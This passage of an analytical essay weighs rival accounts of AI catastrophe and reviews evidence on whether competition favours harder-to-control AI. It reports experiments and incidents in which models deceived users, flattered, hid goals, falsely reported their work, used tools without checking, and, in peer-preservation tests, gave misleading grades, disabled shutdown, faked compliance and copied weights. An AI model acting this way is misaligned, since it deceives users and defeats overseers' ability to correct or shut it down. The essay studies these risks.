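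MIRI answers that tests show only how an AI behaves. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching won't tell you whether they would abuse great power. This is a good reason to distrust tests of a very capable AI, but it doesn't show that training will go wrong. Dogs and human evolution are imperfect analogies, since no breeder has produced an animal smarter than the breeder, and evolution had no breeder.

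Reviewers disagreed about how well the book makes its case. In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds it easier to read than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", and complains that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. The book is deliberately blunt. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a split between campaigners who think moderate language keeps governments and universities listening, and MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of careful messages. CAIS's 22-word statement was an example of the moderate approach.

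Mechanize, a start-up whose critics say its work will destroy the world, treats the book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom. In an essay reproduced in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the company objects that no evidence could prove such predictions wrong. The objection has some merit, because MIRI says that many of the worst problems won't appear until AI is more capable, so good behaviour by today's systems does little to reassure it. But MIRI does cite bad behaviour as a warning, including a 2024 experiment in which an Anthropic model hid secret instructions during tests. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment shows that an AI can hide a goal, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

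MIRI's *The problem* (2025) gives a partial answer. It argues that we can't predict what a superintelligent AI would do, but most of the goals it might have would be bad for us, so our ignorance doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. That would be convincing if training picked goals at random, but training plainly influences what an AI does. The question is how much of that influence would survive in a far more capable system. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right, but the mere possibility that the influence wouldn't survive doesn't justify 90% confidence.

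### Whether Hendrycks describes the rival view fairly

In the appendix to his 2023 paper, Hendrycks contrasts his "evolutionary" view with what he calls the "Unreliable Training Causes Misalignment" view, in a table of twelve rows. He says he is describing a cluster of beliefs, and he doesn't attribute them all to one person. He also wrote it more than two years before the book came out. Five of the contrasts matter most here:

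| The rival view, according to Hendrycks | Hendrycks's own view | Does it fit Yudkowsky and MIRI? |
|---|---|---|
| The only AI that matters is in the top laboratory's server room | Many AI agents matter | Only partly |
| AIs will intend to disempower humanity | AIs can be selfish with or without intent | Misleading |
| Instrumental convergence | Fitness convergence | Yes |
| Any misalignment means doom | Some misalignment is inevitable | Roughly, for superintelligent AI |
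| Alignment needs one airtight solution | Many technical and social measures reduce the risk | Mostly |

Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses Yudkowsky's argument that creating many equally powerful AIs with different goals would not save us. The AIs might cooperate so well that they acted as a single AI, and might treat humans as an unchecked government would. He thinks our chances are about the same whether there is one AI or many.

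The number of AIs does affect what people should do beforehand. If one AI will dominate, it makes sense to slow the race and concentrate on aligning that one. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes this as roughly the stated strategy of the leading Western laboratories. If many AIs keep competing and copying themselves, aligning one of them would do much less to keep humans in control.

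Hendrycks is least fair about intent. MIRI says an AI could be dangerous without human-like desires or emotions, and would treat a person who got in its way much as it would treat a wall. Disempowering humanity would be a means to some other goal. The accounts still differ, because MIRI's dangerous AI has to plan. Hendrycks would count a recommendation algorithm as selfish if it spread because it kept people scrolling, even though it doesn't plan anything.

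*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue the same means. One AI might run a railway and another search for new medicines, but each could work out that it would fail if someone switched it off. Fitness convergence doesn't require such reasoning or any intent, because competition pushes AI agents towards whatever helps them spread. The two can also lead to different behaviour. Hendrycks points out that gaining power doesn't always increase fitness, since elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker in places without predators.

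Researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Critics reply that an AI might seek some extra power but far less than it would need to disempower humanity, and that the theorems don't rule this out.

Hendrycks argues that competition rules out some of the stranger scenarios, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks says such an AI would do badly against rivals without this "senseless" obsession. That is true if it spends its resources on paperclips from the start. But a more patient AI could compete exactly as its rivals did and make paperclips only after it had won, so selection would not work against it before then.

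Hendrycks also accuses earlier writers of relying on "fragile mechanisms" such as random failures in training. MIRI, however, thinks current training normally produces the wrong goals, so they wouldn't be a random failure. Hendrycks claims that Lewontin's conditions make his own account more robust, but those conditions don't guarantee that selection will favour selfish AI.

The two accounts have more in common than the table shows. One of Hendrycks's examples of selfish behaviour is an AI that pretends to be good until it is strong enough to pursue its real goals. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the same thing. Flawed training could produce such systems, and competition could then spread them.

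### How society could stop needing people

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why governments, markets and culture serve people as well as they do. It is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government that starves its workers, for example, soon has no tax revenue and no army. David Krueger, who had the idea for CAIS's one-sentence statement, is one of the co-authors.

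If AI can do the work instead, that protection weakens. The process might go like this:

1. Employers replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and better. People lose their wages and can no longer put pressure on anyone by going on strike.
2. AI also takes over management and investment, so fewer decisions about money pass through a human being.
3. Governments get most of their taxes from automated businesses, and use AI for administration, policing and defence. Ignoring the public now costs them less.
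4. AI produces most of the news, entertainment and conversation. Ideas that harm people can spread more easily, because they no longer depend on healthy, productive people to pass them on.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Automated businesses lobby the government, for example, and AI-made media persuade people that handing over decisions is normal.

A general strike that stops 95% of a country's work gets the government's attention within a day, but if people did only 5% of the work, the government might hardly notice a strike. This differs from enfeeblement, where people forget how to run things, because the strikers could be as skilled and well organised as ever.

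Humans could lose control this way without any AI deceiving anyone, seeking power or disobeying an order. The AI at the tax office collects taxes, and the AI at a newspaper writes articles that people want to read. The AI systems don't have to compete with one another either, since the same thing could happen if every employer used identical copies of one model. These systems would be selfish in Hendrycks's broadest sense, because they spread at the expense of the people they replace, but calling them selfish doesn't help explain the loss of control. Employers and governments are the ones competing, and they would have the same reasons to automate if AI were a passive tool.

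In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud compares this to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, but most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. Kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads. Kings are a weaker example of gradual decline, because they didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II fled a revolution. The aristocracy is a better example, but many aristocrats remained rich and comfortable, so losing power relative to others isn't always a catastrophe.

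### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The most detailed criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding most of the power. He argues that workers may lose their wages, but the income from AI will go to its owners, who will be people. If AIs did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to humans. People with money would also decide which films and news services made a profit, so they would still influence culture.

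Kulveit answers this kind of objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. Critics say that the state can regulate the economy, that culture can influence the state, and that economic power can shape culture. He argues that each point is reasonable alone but relies on another system that is also coming to need people less.

A made-up example shows how much can depend on the state. Suppose people control 90% of a country's wealth, and the other 10% belongs to automated companies that have human shareholders on paper but in practice answer to nobody. People spend much of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the companies reinvest everything and grow by 10%. The companies would control more than half of the wealth in just under 50 years. A tax that took half of their profits would cut their growth to 5%, and their share would stay at 10%. Davidson is right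 that this remedy is simple, but it works only if, as Kulveit says, the government still answers to the public 30 or 40 years into the process.

Davidson would object to the example itself, because he sees no reason why competition would put wealth beyond human control. An owner can let AI make as much money as possible and still keep the profits. One possible reply is that formal ownership may mean little if AI makes every decision about the money. Britain's tax office, for example, collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it.

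Davidson's hardest question is how the people at the very top would lose power. A few dozen politicians and company heads would control the most advanced AI. If it were honest, it would warn them that they were about to lose everything, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. This is more reassuring for the heads of AI companies than for most people, for whom losing influence to a few dozen humans could be nearly as bad as losing it to machines.

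He also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for us, since a well-aligned AI might govern more wisely and less selfishly than people do, and that the process is slow enough that there should be time to respond. But when he tries to build the strongest version of the story, he finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds more that adapt their models. People who use slightly misaligned AI get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify using it. If an AI wastes resources on something pointless, they say it isn't their place to judge. People who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they become a shrinking minority. This version also relies on competition and selection, but people's beliefs are what evolve.

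More recently, Jedlička (2026) argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and his co-authors leave out politics. In their scenario, every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control could similarly produce mass movements, bans or violent conflict while AI is still fairly weak. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

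The possibility of a backlash is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, especially in the early years, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. A revolt that began after AI had replaced them would be much less likely to succeed.

### Comparing the three accounts

The three accounts predict different early signs and recommend different remedies:

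| | Natural selection (Hendrycks) | Flawed training (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely first sign | AI with looser limits takes customers from safer AI | Capable AI resists correction or behaves well only in tests, even without commercial pressure | People's share of income and decisions falls while AI does as its owners ask |
| Central remedy | Reduce competition and change which systems spread | Stop building more capable AI until someone can align it | Protect people's economic, political and cultural influence |
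| Would aligning every system be enough? | Only while nobody gained by building a less aligned one | Yes, for preventing an AI takeover | No |

Some evidence would fit more than one account. Mass unemployment, for instance, would fit both natural selection and gradual disempowerment. The flawed-training account is the hardest to check in advance, because a sufficiently capable AI might show no sign of its real goals until it was too late to stop it.

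The remedies can also conflict. If a company solved inner alignment, its AI would be safer to use, so employers and governments would probably hand over more work to it, and faster. This would remove the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, but could speed up the process that Kulveit and his colleagues describe. Kulveit and his colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping that process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that much of the work of stopping it would have to come after an AI system was built, in managing how society uses it and making sure people can still meet their needs.

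Whether alignment would be enough also depends on whom the AI is aligned with, since an AI that faithfully served a terrorist would be aligned with its user. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. He adds that much alignment research speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treating the gradual loss of human power as the default outcome even if every AI serves its user and developer.

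The three accounts differ most clearly in an unlikely case, where one company makes all the world's AI from a single design. Natural selection would then have almost no variation to act on, so Hendrycks's main worry would largely disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect the same catastrophe once the AI was capable enough. On the third account, employers and governments would still compete with one another, so they would have reason to replace people with the company's perfectly obedient machines.

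## Does competition favour AI that is harder to control?

If Hendrycks is right, AI systems with looser limits should take customers from more cautious ones. For that to happen, three things must be true:

1. Some AI systems deceive people, exceed their instructions or resist shutdown more than others do.
2. These traits help a system win users or stay in use.
3. Systems with these traits gain ground from one generation of models to the next.

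An AI system could easily have a trait that makes it harder to control without gaining a competitive advantage from it. Philosophers who compare AI to domesticated animals expect buyers and developers to select against bad behaviour when they notice it. Most experiments have tested only whether models have these traits, since researchers can test a model's honesty in a laboratory but not whether anyone would buy it.

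### Models tuned to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience makes a model more deceptive. They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The training worked like this:

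1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. Twenty simulated people read both, explained what they thought and chose one. GPT-4o mini played all twenty, each with a different biography.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a version called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. The models had instructions to stay truthful, and GPT-4o checked their messages for deception and other harms.

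With text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of its sales contests, 54.9% of its election contests and 52.4% of its social media contests. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. Most kinds of bad behaviour also became more common:

| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
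| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% |

Some of the false claims were minor. The listing for a watch case didn't mention its material, but a trained model described the case as soft, flexible silicone. A news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and a trained model's post said 80.

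El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing in their abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Even that increase is shaky, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and only one check showed a difference. In that check, it flagged 18 of the untrained model's 1,024 pitches and 28 of the trained model's. In each of the other two, it flagged 26 for each model. The abstract also pairs the 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the simpler training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

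Other results are more robust. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which would mean about 31,000 more false posts per million. Populist rhetoric increased in both models under both training methods.

Training a model to be popular can make it more deceptive, but this doesn't show that deception made the messages popular. After the simpler training, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often, but its sales barely rose. Llama spread less disinformation on social media after training, yet its posts did better. Perhaps audiences like vivid, detailed messages, and a model that adds details will get some of them wrong. El and Zou could test whether deception itself helps by comparing how customers respond to misleading and honest pitches from the same model. The difference would correspond to the covariance between deception and fitness in the Price equation.

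The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by demographics, such as age, education and income, instead of by a biography. The models' average gains were at least as large as before in most cases. Populism and misrepresentation again increased, by 19% and 18% on average, but disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

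Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product description, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But they judged only the description, whereas someone who bought the watch case would find out what it was made of. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims. Their experiment doesn't measure the returns, bad reviews and lawsuits that might follow a sale.

A model that misleads customers may still be under its seller's control, since a dishonest seller may want it to mislead them. But the models had been instructed to stay truthful, so departing from that was a mild form of disobedience. Developers can limit this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media, and anyone can train an open model without asking OpenAI.

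CAIS researchers had made an early attempt to answer the same question in 2023. In their MACHIAVELLI benchmark, AI agents played 134 text adventure games and were measured on the lies they told, the injuries they caused and their attempts to gain power, as well as the points they scored. Agents that learned only to score points tended to behave worse, though the researchers could make agents behave better while keeping some of their success. The games' writers decided what earned points, so the benchmark doesn't show what customers would reward.

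### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

Users helped select for flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In April 2025, an update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Users had favoured flattery when rating individual answers, but many of them disliked the resulting model.

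GPT-4o itself was harder to withdraw. Free users lost it as soon as GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users.

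OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it. Fans in China, who need special software to reach ChatGPT, wrote to OpenAI's investors. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going in October. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that people could run it themselves, which he compared to keeping the finished dish without asking for the recipe.

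Hendrycks predicted that charming AI systems would become hard to switch off. What happened with GPT-4o partly supports this prediction. The model did nothing to protect itself, but its users' affection kept it in the app for about six more months. This fits his claim that a system can be selfish without intending anything.

OpenAI then retired it anyway, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it. In a service with 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people. The figure also understates the model's appeal, because free users couldn't choose it and everyone else got a newer model by default. OpenAI could still afford to lose the users who cared most about the model, but a smaller company that got half its income from such users might have kept it.

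A retired model's traits can also carry over to its successors. OpenAI says it used feedback about GPT-4o to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to give users more control over the models' tone, so GPT-4o's charm may still be present in them. But one user complained on Reddit that GPT-5.2 was patronising and kept trying to calm people down, so it's unclear how much of that charm remains.

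GPT-4o lasted longer in other companies' software than in ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest version from developers on 23 October 2026 and the rest on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Digital Matters warns website owners that their plug-ins may run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative due to be withdrawn the same day. This resembles Hendrycks's other reason why an AI might be hard to switch off, which is that people have built their work around it. Such dependence could explain why OpenAI planned to keep GPT-4o available to developers for 11 months after ChatGPT users lost it, though OpenAI may simply give developers longer notice.

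None of this shows that GPT-4o was disobedient. OpenAI could change or remove it whenever it liked, and the main obstacle was public anger. If OpenAI published the weights, as the campaigner wanted, no company could withdraw the model again.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was harder to control. OpenAI had planned to release it in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. It wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, was less "lazy", and could handle complex jobs by itself, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without checking with the user, and used outside tools when that could be risky.

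OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and gave no new date. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which cites Reuters. As the domestication argument predicts, OpenAI gave up a more capable product, and it did so shortly before its annual developer conference.

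The same case supports part of Hendrycks's argument, because usefulness and disobedience seem to have increased together. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Customers want an agent that keeps working when a task gets difficult. If training for persistence also produces agents that keep working when they should stop and ask, selection for persistence will also favour overreach unless someone tests for it.

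OpenAI's tests caught a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra that could have helped it sell, at least for a while, because customers might not have rejected the model themselves. Someone whose agent falsely reports that it has tested some code may be pleased with the agent until the code fails, and may never connect the failure with the report.

It is hard to know how often this happens. OpenAI made the decision after hundreds of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and when a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model. We also don't know how many models with smaller faults pass such tests. Oversight holds back loosely constrained agents only if it catches enough of them, and we can't estimate that share from one well-known removal.

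The older GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, although OpenAI had warned that the model could sometimes evade human oversight. OpenAI also hopes to build future GPT-6 models from GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to behave as an assistant. Those models may inherit the deception if it came from the base model, but OpenAI can avoid it in them if it came from the later training.

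### Whether AI systems favour one another

Hendrycks also expects AI agents to favour one another over humans, because they share more information with other AIs than with humans. Researchers have looked for this favouritism by studying which text AI models prefer and how they act when another AI faces shutdown.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a human and one by an AI. They used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They then had people make the same choices without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 wrote the AI's version, the results were:

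| Subject | AI models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If AI models chose AI-written text only because it was better, people should have chosen it about as often. For products, people chose it clearly less often than the models did. The gap was much smaller for papers and films. When GPT-3.5 was the writer, there was almost no gap for films, with models choosing the AI's version 56% of the time and people 57%.

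Only 13 people took part, six for each subject, and all were research assistants rather than real shoppers. In an earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI-AI Bias* (2024), the models had to choose, but people could also answer that they had no preference. Those answers counted against the AI's text. When they are excluded, people's preference for GPT-4's summaries of papers rises from 60% to 65%. The researchers called the result for papers inconclusive and acknowledged that AI models might simply be better shoppers than people.

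Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first, as Llama did 73% of the time with products. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so this tendency is more likely to hide a preference for AI text than to create one.

Even if the preference is real, it doesn't seem to be based on kinship. In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 chose its own product descriptions over human ones 74% of the time, but chose GPT-4's over human ones 89% of the time. A model that favoured its closest relatives should have chosen its own descriptions more often than GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 may have preferred GPT-4's writing style.

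Job applications provide better evidence of self-preference. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied what happens when applicants use AI to polish their CVs and employers use AI to screen them. In an early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), they report that models preferred CVs they had written themselves to those by humans or other models, even when the quality was the same. The bias against human-written CVs ranged from 68% to 88% across the main models.

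This kind of preference could help a model spread even if the model had no loyalty. If most employers screened applications with one company's model, job-seekers would have a reason to pay for the same model. But this would help whichever model was already popular, whether or not it was easy to control. It would also put people who wrote their own applications at a disadvantage, so it fits Hendrycks's prediction of displacement better than his prediction about disobedient AI.

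Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested for behaviour closer to disobedience. They gave a model a task such as grading another AI agent's work, where an honest grade would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The model also learned how well the two had worked together. All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other agent without being told to. They gave misleading grades, disabled the shutdown system, pretended to comply when they expected to be watched, or copied the agent's weights to another server. They did so more often when the other agent had been cooperative, in up to 99% of cases.

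*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of these models, found the same pattern in most scenarios. It then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human and the AI at rates that did not differ significantly.

This is evidence against kinship, which should make a model do more for another AI than for a person. The models' behaviour looks more like reciprocity, since they gave more protection to those with a good record of cooperation. It could also come from a general reluctance to do harm, since some Claude models openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. But with 50 runs on each side, the experiment could miss a difference of nearly 20 percentage points, so a weaker preference for AI is still possible. Hendrycks also expects reciprocity to end when humans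 have nothing left to offer. The experiment couldn't test this because the human had the same record as the AI.

Some critics think the experiment produced the behaviour, because the models may have detected that they were in a simulation. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays this criticism from Axios, along with a reply from Yujin Potter, one of the researchers: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." A model could be dangerous without such a motive, but if it was only following the cues of an obviously fictional scenario, it might behave differently in real use.

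The replication also suggests that developers could think they had removed this trait when they had only changed its form. It followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of misbehaviour stayed roughly the same, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1, but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 while the rate of pretending to comply rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for copying would have seen a large improvement. However, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected other agents less than smaller ones, so the trait doesn't necessarily grow with ability.

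Hamilton's rule suggests that protecting other agents could raise fitness if the agents are copies of the same model. Their relatedness is then 1, so the copy need only gain more fitness than its protector loses. But a company that caught one agent inflating another's grades would have reason to retrain or replace every copy, since they are identical. The resulting loss of fitness could easily exceed the gain from saving one copy.

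### Measuring what spreads

The experiments and OpenAI's two decisions answer different parts of the question:

| Evidence | Does the trait exist? | Does it raise fitness? | Does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Yes, in two small models | Possibly, but the trained models may have won for other reasons | No test |
| GPT-4o | Yes, as flattery and charm | Yes, for a time | Perhaps, through later models' personalities |
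| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, in OpenAI's tests | No, because OpenAI withheld it | Depends on what its successors inherit |
| Laurito and colleagues | Probably, for product descriptions | No test | No test |
| Potter and colleagues | Yes, in simulated tasks | No test | No test |

To find out whether AI that is harder to control is spreading, researchers would need to compare how widely people use each model with how strictly it keeps to its limits. The Price equation shows why they would also need to compare each model with its successor.

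Suppose three models share the market, and a standard test measures how often each exceeds its instructions. A year later, customers have moved towards the loosest model, but each developer has also replaced its model with a stricter one:

| Model | Share of use at first | Share a year later | Violations at first | Successor's violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 2% | 1.5% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 4% | 3% |
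| C | 20% | 30% | 10% | 6% |

At first the average rate of violations, weighted by use, is 4.2%. If the models had stayed the same, the change in customers' choices would have raised it to 5.0%, so selection adds 0.8 percentage points. But the successors bring the average down to 3.3%, so transmission subtracts 1.7 points. Competition favours loose models in this market, as Hendrycks fears, yet the average model becomes easier to control. The fall in the average therefore doesn't mean that customers preferred strict models. If developers stopped improving their models' behaviour, the average would start to rise.

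Real figures would be harder to interpret. Model C might have gained customers because it was cheaper or more capable, rather than because its limits were loose. Researchers would have to compare models of similar price and ability, or the same model before and after its developer changed its limits. They would also need data from several generations of models, because a trait that helps a model one year may hurt it the next. And they would have to identify models that behave well only when they detect signs of a test.

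Companies that sell AI agents could already collect some of this evidence, because some coding agents let users decide whether the agent must ask permission before it acts. The agent is the same either way, so differences in price and ability can't explain the user's choice. If users who turned off the permission requests got more done and rarely turned them back on, that would show that people choose looser limits when they can. If many of them turned the requests back on after the agent deleted something important, the domestication argument would look stronger.

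## Do rivals give up safeguards under pressure?

Users can switch off an AI agent's permission requests only if its developer lets them, so this safeguard depends heavily on how developers respond when a rival offers a product with fewer limits. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that competition can "compel actors to deploy unsafe AIs or cede control" to them. If so, a developer's wish to be careful offers little protection.

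Competition can make a safeguard ineffective in two ways. A company may drop it to keep up with less careful rivals, or keep it and lose customers to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, experienced some of both in 2026. In February it withdrew a promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind, because other companies might not pause too. In March the US Department of Defense moved to ban Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop limits on their military use. Yet in November Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, although no law required it to.

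### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has had a published policy on catastrophic risks since September 2023. The original version, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures can't keep pace with them. This requirement applied regardless of what anyone else did. For example, if Anthropic's security had been too weak to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, it would have had to pause training more powerful ones even if OpenAI continued.

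The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 edition) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

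What remains is a set of promises that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
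| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

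The table doesn't cover a company that is level with a careless rival, which is the situation CAIS worries about most. The first row may not apply often, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

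Anthropic may still do more than it has promised. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations. The loss of the old promise matters mainly to people who don't trust the company's leaders, because they can no longer hold the leaders to it. But that promise was never very secure, since Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked.

The revision is good evidence for CAIS's claim. Even a company founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety gave up a promise for almost exactly the reason CAIS had predicted. The company writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise merely because it expected a careless rival.

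OpenAI had made a similar exception a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", the company "may adjust" its own requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI attached four conditions to it:

- It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".
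- It would "publicly acknowledge that we are making an adjustment".
- It would check that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It would "still keep safeguards at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose one company releases a model that helps with cyberattacks and has no safeguards, which raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%. A second company might calculate that weakening its own safeguards would add only 0.3 percentage points, because most attackers can already use the first company's model. It could reasonably say that this isn't a meaningful increase, and so could a third company that added 0.2 points. The duty to stay more protective than the rival limits how much OpenAI could weaken its safeguards, but the least careful company would still set that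 limit for everyone else.

OpenAI's clause permitting weaker safeguards shows that in 2025 the company wanted to keep that option, but not that it has weakened any safeguards.

### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

According to TechRadar's *Illegal and baseless*, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic insisted on a few contractual limits on the government's use of them and raised its concerns publicly.

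In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The label lets the government stop its contractors and their suppliers from using a company's products. Officials have traditionally reserved such powers for suppliers that are hostile or compromised by an enemy.

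Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The law behind that designation deals with the danger that an "adversary" will tamper with a military system. Her order still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. A customer can reject a vendor's terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But under her ruling, the government can't punish the vendor by ordering other agencies to cut ties with it or by forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

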